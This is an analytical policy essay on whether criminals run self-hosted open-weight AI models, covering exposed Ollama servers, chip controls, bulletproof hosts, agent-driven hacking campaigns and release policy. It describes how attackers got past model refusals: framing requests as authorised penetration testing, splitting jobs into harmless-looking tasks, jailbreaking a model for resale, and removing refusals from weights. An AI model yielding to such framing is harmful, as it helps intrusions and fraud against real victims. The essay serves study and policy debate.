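In 2025, Apple sold a desktop computer for about $10,000 with 512 GB of memory that its graphics processor can use. Three of them could hold Kimi K3's weights at 4 bits, with 136 GB left over. They would run the model slowly, but that may be fast enough for a fraudster who sends a few dozen emails a day, and three desktop computers in a spare room would not look unusual. In a reply to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon points out that computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes some weapons easier to control.

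Smaller models also catch up with what larger ones could do earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate comes from benchmarks, and small models often do better on benchmarks than on long, messy tasks, so the delay for a capable agent may be longer. If the delay is about a year, control over large hardware keeps a given ability away from most home users for about that long. That could help against hacking, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws, but it helps little against invoice fraud, for which small models are probably good enough already.

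### A scan of exposed servers

Many people already run models on machines that no AI company supervises. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a search for machines running Ollama, a popular free program for running models locally. Over 293 days, security researchers and Censys, a company that maps the internet, found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries.

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is running on, so the scan could detect it only where somebody had changed that setting and opened it to the internet. The scan missed offenders who left the setting alone or used a different program, so the total is not a count of self-hosted models or of criminals. It also includes machines that came and went. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced roughly three quarters of the observations. Home internet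 addresses change, so the scan may have counted some machines twice.

Just over 48% of the hosts, or about 84,000, advertised tool calling, which agents need. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that people have set these systems up to act. But many recent models come with tool calling built in, and a host can advertise it without being connected to anyone's email or files, so the figure is better evidence of how many hosts could run an agent than of how many do.

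SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts, about one in 900, with standard instructions telling the model to drop its safeguards. The true number of hosts running models without safeguards is higher, since the researchers could read only the instructions that hosts exposed, and a model with its refusals trained out needs no such instructions.

The most common models in the scan had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed formats the researchers saw used 4 bits. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 7 GB, which an ordinary gaming computer can run. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families by every count the researchers used. The machines belong to tens of thousands of people, but the models come from a few developers. SentinelLABS argues that this makes the developers' decisions before release unusually important, because nobody supervises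 the machines afterwards.

Roughly a third of the hosts were with the largest cloud companies, which can suspend a customer or cut off a machine. Another third were on home and telecom networks, where SentinelLABS found that security teams often have no contract with the owner and no legal authority to intervene. The researchers couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method, so a victim might not know where to send a complaint.

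Strangers can also send work to an open server if it has no password. The owner pays for the electricity, and investigators who trace the strangers' requests find the owner's address.

### Chips that could check their own use

Export rules are meant to keep powerful chips out of particular countries. Since 2022, the United States has required licences to send its most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow the development of Chinese models and military technology. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

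Such rules could make it harder for a host in a restricted country to offer the largest models. They don't affect an offender who already has a suitable computer, or one who buys a chip in a country where its maker sells it freely. An offshore operator can also run the model on a machine in a country with plenty of chips and use an uncooperative host only to send the emails and receive the replies.

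On-chip mechanisms would go further by building the control into the hardware. They rely on a secret key that the manufacturer puts in each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a genuine chip sent them.

One use is to check where a chip is. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the computer measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 2,000 km, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have been busy. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region, but can't by itself show that it has been smuggled elsewhere.

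A manufacturer could also build chips that run at full speed only while they hold a signed licence, which the owner would have to renew every few months. If police learned that someone was using a group of chips for crime, the licensing authority could refuse to renew their licences. This would work on the user's own hardware, which hardly any other control can reach. It would also give whoever issues the licences the power to switch off chips used by hospitals, newspapers and foreign governments, and a hacker who stole the signing key might be able to do the same.

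A third possibility is for the chip to report which software or model it is running. The agent ID scheme lacks such a report, which a tax office could use to compare the running weights with the certified ones. But the report only helps those who request it, and a company that receives a forged invoice by email has no reason to request one from the sender's chip.

Some of the technology for chip-level controls already exists. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can produce a signed report of their identity and the low-level software they are running, which customers use to protect confidential data. In December 2025 the company said it had built optional software that could help data-centre operators check where their chips were. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed making location checks compulsory for advanced chips sold abroad. Nvidia has opposed anything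 that would let outsiders disable a chip, and in August 2025 it said its products contained no kill switches.

Chips already in use mostly escape these mechanisms. A manufacturer can't add a protected key to a finished chip. It can offer new software for chips that already have a key, but an owner who wants no supervision won't install it. The owner can also keep the machine offline except when the agent needs to send something. If every chip sold from 2028 had a compulsory licence and older chips lasted eight years, unlicensed chips would still be working in 2035. Small models would also improve, so the same old graphics card would run better agents each year.

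Chip controls are least effective against small models. Most proposals concern data-centre chips, because governments worry most about who trains and runs the largest models. A licensing scheme that could stop a 7 GB model would have to cover gaming cards, laptops and eventually phones, and few governments could justify that to prevent invoice fraud.

### When the host doesn't care

A victim or investigator who can trace an agent to a rented machine will usually complain to the host. Respectable hosts have staff who read such complaints and suspend customers who break the rules. This works without a court order and often across borders, because the host wants to keep its reputation and its own suppliers.

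Some hosts, known as bulletproof hosts, promise customers that they will ignore complaints, or will warn customers about them and move them to a new address. These hosts rent to fraudsters, ransomware gangs and sellers of stolen passwords, and they could also rent to the operator of an AI agent.

Sanctions can restrict an offshore host's business even if nobody in its home country shuts it down. On July 1, 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a bulletproof host based in St Petersburg, along with its leaders and a British company that it used as a front. The Treasury accused Aeza of renting servers to ransomware and password-stealing gangs. The sanctions barred Americans from doing business with it and gave banks and network companies elsewhere good reason to stay away.

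Within weeks of the July sanctions, researchers saw Aeza moving internet addresses to a different network. In November 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, another company registered in Britain, which it said Aeza had been using to move its operations out of reach of the sanctions. It also named companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it said had helped. Because of the sanctions, Aeza had to give up its name and lost some suppliers and presumably some customers, but the service had carried on for more than four months.

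Seizing the servers does more, where police can reach them. In February 2025, Dutch police took offline 127 servers in Amsterdam belonging to Zservers, another bulletproof host with Russian operators, even though the company's managers were abroad.

An operator who has kept a copy of the agent's weights can recover from either measure. At 100 megabits a second, he can send a 15 GB model to a new host in 20 minutes. Kimi K3's 1.4 TB would take about 31 hours, and the new host would need enough powerful chips to run it. Action against hosts is therefore a bigger obstacle for agents that use the largest models, and delays the operator of a small one by little more than an afternoon.

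## What do offenders actually run?

Few known offenders seem to move a model from one uncooperative host to the next. In most published cases, they used a commercial service or an open-weight model that nobody is known to have altered. But companies discover and report some kinds of misuse far more often than others, so these cases are a poor guide to how common self-hosting is. Most are also computer intrusions, and very few involve ordinary fraud.

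### Fourteen countries in eleven days

The largest recent case is an espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group that the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group began using AI agents on October 17, 2026. Over the next 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. A person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points, and the agents did most of the other work.

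CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders went on to work inside the networks of nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports about 140 compromised organisations, including those where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attack had succeeded.

The agents ran on ARTEX, a free program that connects a model to hacking tools. It comes without a model, but users can connect it to models from many providers, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) lists DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM", which the company could not identify.

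It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek on its own machines or reached it through a service. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* suggests that the group may have run models itself to save money and may also have paid for subscriptions to other models, but both suggestions are conjecture. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike expects small teams to pair ARTEX with "commercially available" models. That description fits either arrangement, since people can buy access to DeepSeek or download it.

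Saving money is a weak reason to think that Vapor Panda hosted the model itself. In a single intrusion, the agents that planned the work processed about 1.4 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the security company Forescout tested DeepSeek V3.2 in 2026, it paid less than $0.70 for about 12 million tokens. At that rate, 1.4 billion would cost roughly $80. The same input would cost up to $7,000 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at up to $5 per million tokens. Vapor Panda may have used another version of DeepSeek, and discounts for repeated text could lower both figures. Still, an $80 bill would give the group little reason to buy data-centre chips, although a state-backed group may already have some.

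If the group did use DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have seen the group's requests and closed its account, but investigators in the victims' countries could not have forced the Chinese company to do either. For them the agent would have been effectively offshore, even though developers have the most control when they host the model themselves. CrowdStrike could warn the victims but could not cut off the group's access to the model, and the campaign was still active when CrowdStrike described it.

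### A campaign on Anthropic's service

Anthropic had more control over a campaign it disclosed in November 2025. It said that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including banks, technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

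The model's refusals failed because the attackers passed the job off as defensive testing and split it into tasks that looked harmless. Monitoring worked, but late. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, closed the accounts over about ten days as it found them, and told the affected organisations. Vapor Panda's agents attacked more than 200 organisations in about as many days, so a provider that needs ten days to respond could now be too late to stop most of a campaign.

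Anthropic could also count the targets and describe the attackers' methods in detail because it held the records. CrowdStrike learned much of what it knows about Vapor Panda because the group's control server intermittently exposed its files and the agents' transcripts to outsiders by mistake (Bot Mutiny, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek*, 2026).

### Smaller cases

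Several other reports describe smaller groups and people working alone. An FBI alert of November 13, 2026, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, covers two large thefts involving ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a lone operator in Zhuhai, China, whom Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* draws on the Taiwanese security companies TeamT5 and CyCraft. The security company Deepwatch reports on a suspected state campaign in Asia.

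| Offender | Target | Scale | Model and deployment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably one person based in China | South Korean financial institutions | Personal data of about 67,000 people | ARTEX, with an unknown model | iTnews; The Vanguard USA |
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | ConnectWise Cloud Backup | Access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems | ARTEX, with an unknown model | iTnews; The Vanguard USA |
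| Chinese-speaking operators | Educational institutions in Africa and Latin America | Control of administrators' accounts within four days | Reportedly on the attackers' own server | Help Net Security |
| Lone operator in Zhuhai | Systems in three countries | Limited, with no target fully compromised | DeepSeek, deployment unclear | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Suspected Chinese state group | Government, supply-chain and financial systems | Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan | DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Code | Deepwatch |
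| Slime22, a hacking group | A Taiwanese technology company | One company | Claude Code | NDTV |
| A seller of hacking software with about ten staff | A Western think tank | One employee's message database | ChatGPT, on OpenAI's service | NDTV |

The attack on educational institutions looks most like self-hosting, but the attackers may have run only the controlling program on their server and sent its requests to a model elsewhere. The campaign that combined DeepSeek with Claude Code is also ambiguous, because Claude Code is a program that users can connect to another company's model. Anthropic's servers may have handled some of the work or none of it.

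Genians, a South Korean security company, found several indications that the North Korean group Kimsuky had used and experimented with locally run models. This is more direct evidence than a guess based on cost, but it doesn't show how much the group relied on them.

Other offenders use hosted models at someone else's expense. In October and early November 2026, decoy systems run by Amazon recorded a campaign to steal the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The thieves used the stolen keys to run agents that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA. Customer checks do little to stop this because the account belongs to a real customer who has already passed them.

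None of these accounts mentions a model altered to remove its refusals. The FBI alert suggests that attackers don't need one, because the original will help them if they claim to have permission. It reports that the most common models on attacker-controlled ARTEX servers were DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because of their "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing" (authorised attempts to break into a system).

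### The precedent of abuse imagery

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These totals include only the videos its analysts found, regardless of which models produced them, so they show how fast the problem grew but not how many offenders ran a model themselves.

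These offenders have unusually strong reasons to avoid a hosted service. They can't pass the request off as legitimate work the way an intruder can by claiming to test a client's security. A provider can screen the finished image as well as the request, and American providers must report such material when they find it. Image generators are also small enough to run on a good gaming computer, so an offender doesn't have to rent computing power.

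Other crimes share some of these features. A blackmailer who wants fabricated sexual images of a teenager also has no plausible cover story and can use a small model, so he has good reason to switch to an altered one too. The invoice fraudster could also use a small model, but he has less need to leave hosted models because he can pass his requests off as ordinary bookkeeping. A group that wants to break into a foreign ministry has a workable cover story and gains a lot from a more capable model. The move to altered image models is therefore a good precedent for the blackmailer but a weak one for the other two.

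### Why local use is rarely reported

A provider can search its own records for misuse, count the accounts involved and publish what it finds. If an offender runs a model locally, investigators have to rely on what he leaves with his victims, what police find on a seized machine, or what he carelessly exposes.

Victims usually have little evidence of which model an offender used. A forged invoice looks much the same whether a hosted model, a local model or a careful person wrote it. Intrusions leave more evidence, but NDTV reports that even TeamT5's specialists couldn't always tell which model the attackers had used. The hacking-software seller's case became known because researchers found thousands of the company's screenshots on a public shared drive.

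Offenders also try to avoid detection. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software. If the agents had used only those machines, CrowdStrike would have had less to report.

The public record can overstate how often offenders use hosted models if investigators identify and publish a larger share of those cases. To use invented numbers, suppose offenders commit 1,000 crimes with AI, 300 using hosted models and 700 using self-hosted ones. If investigators identify and publish 10% of the hosted cases but only 1% of the self-hosted ones, the record contains 30 hosted cases and 7 self-hosted ones. Hosted models then account for about 81% of the published cases but only 30% of the crimes.

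Now suppose the true figures are the other way round, with 700 hosted crimes and 300 self-hosted ones. The record would contain 70 hosted cases and 3 self-hosted ones, a hosted share of about 96%. Either way, a reader of the published cases would conclude that criminals overwhelmingly use commercial services. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so a low count of self-hosted cases is weak evidence that self-hosting is rare, and no evidence that it is common.

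The record also lacks some misuse of hosted models, because not every provider looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. Western companies that publish reports may therefore appear to have a bigger problem than competitors that don't. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment on TeamT5's findings.

The record also covers intrusions better than other crimes, because security companies are paid to watch networks. A fraudster who emails a fake invoice may never touch the machines they monitor. His victim complains to a bank or the police, who have little reason to ask which model wrote the email. Much of the evidence on intrusions also comes from firms that sell protection against them. This gives the firms a reason to emphasise a new threat, though their findings may still be accurate.

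Criminals' conversations don't depend on a provider's records, so they avoid part of this problem. Researchers at Forescout read underground forums and Telegram channels in 2025 and again in 2026. In 2025 they found many advertisements for unrestricted models made for criminals. By 2026 these advertisements had nearly disappeared, and members were telling newcomers to use commercial services or run open models locally. This suggests that offenders use both, but people who post advice on forums may not be typical, and their posts don't establish which models were used in actual crimes.

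### Why offenders choose one or the other

When Forescout ran its tests, quality was a strong reason to use a commercial model. It gave eight then-current models two exercises in writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, completed both. But when asked to find serious flaws in a real program, Claude succeeded in three of five attempts, while Kimi reported false flaws every time. DeepSeek V3.2 and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro each succeeded once in five attempts. All of these models are now several releases old, and the open-weight ones have improved. The test suggests that the capability lag can be larger on a real task than on an exercise.

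Models with their refusals removed did badly in Forescout's earlier tests. In 2025 one such model, a small version of DeepSeek, reported flaws that didn't exist and failed to produce a working exploit. Removing the refusals probably didn't cause these failures, since an unaltered Qwen model with 72 billion parameters failed the same tasks.

Services are also often cheaper and more convenient than self-hosting. A provider spreads the cost of its chips over many customers, and the user has nothing to install or maintain. TeamT5's researchers had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, an open-weight model more capable than DeepSeek's, and thought hackers found it too expensive to run. Stolen subscriptions, which Forescout saw advertised on several forums, make a service cheaper still.

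Models sold to criminals are a poor bargain. The seller of Xanthorox, one of the few still on offer, quoted Forescout $8,000 a year, or $2,800 for a one-month trial, and could not produce any favourable reviews. Earlier research suggested that Xanthorox was Google's Gemini with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get a model past its refusals. If so, some buyers paid a large premium for what they thought was a private model while their requests went to Google.

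Self-hosting appeals to offenders mainly because it offers secrecy and lets them avoid refusals. The reporters Ding and Anderson say that hackers like open-weight systems because they can run them locally and change their settings.

An offender can use a tolerant provider in an uncooperative country instead of hosting a model himself. This may give him much of the convenience of a supervised service and much of the secrecy of a computer at home, if he doesn't mind the company or its government reading his requests.

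Refusal already affects which service people choose. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex declined both of Forescout's exploit exercises. Forum members were abandoning newer ChatGPT models because of their stricter safeguards, and many moved to Claude, another closed model, instead of hosting their own. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to bypass than DeepSeek's.

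Refusal does make misuse harder for real offenders, who change models to avoid it. This gives some support to the view that people drop out when misuse takes more effort. But many of them only switched to another hosted service, which takes much less effort than running a model at home. If every large provider became as strict as OpenAI, more offenders would have to choose between giving up and hosting a model themselves. So few have faced that choice that the present record can't be used to predict how many would give up.

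### What would show that offenders are moving?

The most useful evidence would come from seized computers. If police forces recorded whether each machine held a model, whether someone had altered it and whether the owner had used it for the crime, they could compare one year with the next. They would have to examine the same kinds of cases with the same methods each year, or an apparent increase might only mean that officers had started looking for models.

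For intrusions, a control server's settings could show where it sends its requests. An address on the same machine or network would suggest self-hosting, and a provider's address would suggest a service. According to the FBI, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages open to the internet by early November 2026. Some of these may not have belonged to criminals. Investigators could largely settle the open question about Vapor Panda if they reported the model names and the addresses that received the requests for servers they had lawfully seized or examined.

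Tracking groups after a provider closes their accounts would also help show what they run. If a known group carried on at the same speed with equally capable agents and left no trace at any other large service, another provider might have missed it. Many such cases would suggest that groups had set up their own models.

If offenders were switching to self-hosted models, their forums would probably show more requests for hardware and altered models, and less interest in stolen subscriptions. A fall in the price of stolen subscriptions would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean that thieves had stolen more of them.

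A rise in the total number of AI-assisted attacks would not show whether offenders were using hosted or self-hosted models. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of that increase may be due to investigators learning to recognise ARTEX, and the rest could have come from hosted models, self-hosted ones or both.

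## Should weights be held back, or should defences be prepared for their spread?

Governments and developers must decide how to handle new open-weight models without knowing how many offenders run their own models. One option is to hold back the most capable weights, because there is little protection against misuse once they are released. The other is to assume that the same abilities will spread anyway, and to use the time before they do to strengthen defences at the banks, hospitals and companies that criminals will attack.

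Both sides accept that people can remove the refusals from a published model. They disagree about how long restrictions would delay the spread of weights and what a government would have to do to its own citizens to prolong that delay.

### The last point at which anyone can decide

A developer that holds back its weights can still publish them later, but it can't make them private again after that. This is the main worry of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible.

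A government order to withdraw model weights after publication would change little. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that companies might take weights down from their main pages to comply formally, but copies would remain online.

Orders to restrict access to closed models can work. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict access to its Fable 5 model. Anthropic could comply because customers used the model through services it could cut off.

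People can favour holding weights back even if they expect criminals to get the same ability eventually. Their argument is that a release can't be undone if it proves to be a mistake, while an unnecessary delay only makes honest users wait some months.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also use staged release, an option between secrecy and a public download. The developer gives access to a few trusted people first, then to more people as it learns more. Tse and colleagues list several ways to do this, including a hosted service while the developer evaluates the weights, access for vetted researchers and auditors, and downloads for approved users only.

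Downloads for approved users are the riskiest of these, since a single leak ends the restriction. A hosted service avoids this problem but denies honest users the privacy and independence they want from open weights.

Their example is GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. Ding and Anderson add that Z.ai alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights in August 2026. Z.ai co-wrote the framework that cites its release as a good example, so readers have reason to check what the process achieved.

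It did not produce a model that declines to attack networks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the official version refused none of the 13 simulated attacks in a test by the security company Irregular. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The warnings were probably more useful than the review of the model, because an organisation that fixed a flaw in response to them is safer against every attacker who would have used that flaw, whichever model the attacker runs.

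### How dangerous is too dangerous?

Staged release needs a rule for when to stop. Tse and colleagues proposed one in November 2026, after noting that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

They consider four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society can withstand. The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the release crosses the threshold when that risk is more than society can withstand. They argue that a given ability should count as dangerous sooner in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because nobody can supervise a published model and anyone can alter it.

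Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would lead to 100 serious break-ins a year if nobody supervised its use, and that its developer could prevent 90 of them by hosting it. If society can cope with 20 a year, the developer may sell access to the model but shouldn't publish the weights. If hospitals and companies later improve their defences so that the same unsupervised model would cause only 15, the developer can publish them. So even under a rule for holding weights back, the right answer depends partly on how well other people have prepared.

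The framework sorts releases into three zones. Developers may release a green model in full, must stage or restrict the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, the developer can no longer respond, and Tse and colleagues can only suggest that others in the field do so.

The framework doesn't put numbers on any of this. It recommends an overall judgment and accepts that people will reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer that is losing customers to a rival has an obvious reason to reach the conclusion that suits its business. Outside auditors would help, and the framework calls for them when an open-weight model would be more capable than any closed one. Its red lines, borrowed from a companion framework, cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but none is specific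 to fraud.

### China's draft export rules

A government can also take the decision away from the developer. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to ChinaTalk (2026), developers would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any large model that meets one of three thresholds.

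| Threshold | Chinese models above it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in training | None released by October 20, 2026. The largest used about 2 × 10^25 | Misses capable models trained with less computing |
| Two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen models | Developers can build a model just below it |
| A place in the global top ten | Potentially many | Rankings disagree, and a high place on one narrow measure might be enough |

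The computing threshold, which is the same as California's, would have covered no models by itself, because Chinese developers are short of chips and often build models that use only a small part of their network at a time. This design reduces the computing needed but not the number of parameters, so ChinaTalk considers the parameter count a much better way to identify the leading Chinese models.

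The draft also contains outright bans. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), these include bans on tools that use AI to generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

Shivam reports the ministry's assurance that foreigners could still use AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces. This makes sense for China, because customers of a service never receive the weights. It is less reassuring for foreign investigators, who can't compel a Chinese company to hand over its records.

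The draft may not hold back many weights either. The ministry told the South China Morning Post that open-source technology would get immediate clearance upon filing, though the analyst Alex Colville found it unclear what this would mean in practice. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) also describes automatic licences for open-source releases, but the Chinese law firm warns companies not to treat them as in force yet. If clearance is automatic, the rule would give Beijing a record of open-weight releases without preventing them.

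Weights that are already public would be exempt from China's proposed export controls, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on October 16. Companies must now register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. Akin considers it unsettled which activities this interim rule covers, so it's unclear whether it applies to posting weights for anyone to download. The rule didn't stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on November 4, whether or not the company had to register.

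The ministries stopped taking comments on November 15. No final text seems to have appeared by early December, and a note Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on December 3 still describes a proposal.

*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, gives the reasons for the draft as national security and keeping core technology in the country. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mostly about intellectual property. The draft is therefore not mainly a measure against crime, and rules written to protect intellectual property could restrict a huge model that is no use to criminals while ignoring a small one they prefer.

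### Developers hold something back

Some Chinese developers acted before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro by limiting its training data.

Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the government's proposal, and the timing fits. In July, after Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with leading developers, Webster suggested watching for two signs, a closed release from a company that used to publish its best model and an open-weight model with limits required by the government. But Alibaba had already kept a top model to itself by April, apparently for business reasons. There is also no public evidence that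 the government ordered Tencent or Moonshot to make their cuts. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, had said that models would soon be capable enough in cyber and biology to do harm, so the company may have made its cuts simply because it was worried about such harm.

Each company can withhold only its own model. Someone who can't download the new Qwen can use GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark Open instead. Amazon published Ergo while Alibaba was withholding the new Qwen. China's rules wouldn't apply to Ergo, and even if it were Chinese, its 1.1 trillion parameters would put it below their two-trillion threshold.

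### Banning particular models in America

American officials considered limiting which Chinese models Americans may use. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* summarises a New York Times report from the summer of 2026 that the White House preferred to ban specific models on national security grounds.

A ban like this could work on American cloud companies that serve the model and on businesses that build products with it, because the government can identify them and take legal action against them. It would do little about someone who has already downloaded the model to commit fraud, since he is unlikely to comply with an order to delete it. He might lose a convenient place to run a very large model. The ban would mostly hurt honest customers, who chose the Chinese model because it was cheap or because they could run it themselves.

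Technology companies signed an open letter opposing regulation of open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later added their names. Most of the companies behind the letter have something to gain from open-weight models. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to them, that Google DeepMind develops its own, and that many signatories want to weaken OpenAI's and Anthropic's market position. Nvidia, which promotes open models through an alliance on AI security, sells the chips people run them on.

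The companies on the other side have interests too. The Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Both face competition from cheaper Chinese models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes a commentator who took such lobbying as evidence that the companies were worried about that competition. These interests are a good reason to give more weight to tests by people who don't sell models, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong.

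### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that advanced models could make it much easier for bad actors to carry out enormous attacks, and that society is not set up to prevent them. But she thinks an indefinite effort to keep such models from spreading would fail, and would become oppressive as it failed.

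Her argument depends on what a policy is meant to control. A policy aimed at the most advanced model of the moment, which she calls a frontier target, can concentrate on the few organisations with enough computing power to train one. Preventing terrorism or crime is different, because an attacker needs only a model capable enough for the task, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The capability required stays the same while the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Reaching it may take one of the world's largest computing clusters today, but a gaming chip may be enough in a couple of years.

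She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The trend she describes is real, at least for running models. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Training a model from scratch has not become cheap in the same way, but an offender with access to open weights doesn't need to train one.

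Toner would have defenders prepare during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between a closed model reaching a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During that time, everyone knows what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI abilities into defensive software, and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, her list includes screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

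She says that keeping the newest models private for a while is valuable because it lengthens the buffer, and that better forecasts would lengthen it too by letting people start preparing earlier. She has also found that many people who argue for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two, so her practical disagreement with them is quite small. She disagrees much more with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose proposal she is answering and who appear to want permanent restrictions.

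Toner acknowledges that her approach could fail if several new threats arrive together or the necessary changes take too long. It could also fail if somebody finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, because the buffer would then end before anyone knew it had begun.

### Resilience, and the price of control

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more suspicious of restrictions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a government should need a very strong reason to restrict people who have done no harm in order to stop others who might. They want it to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks.

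Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, which have taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation to control. This was somewhat workable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material, its methods are well known, and competitors catch up within months. A government determined to stop the spread would therefore have to keep adding controls, first on open-weight releases, then on access to hosted models, and perhaps eventually on what researchers may publish and where they may work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop.

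This would also reach into people's homes, because a model that can run on a gaming computer is hard to ban without checking what people keep on their computers. Toner complains that some people concerned about AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology.

The American government has tried to stop useful software from spreading before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption, proposed giving the authorities a way into all encrypted communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. These tools have been free for years, and companies use them to fix their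 own programs.

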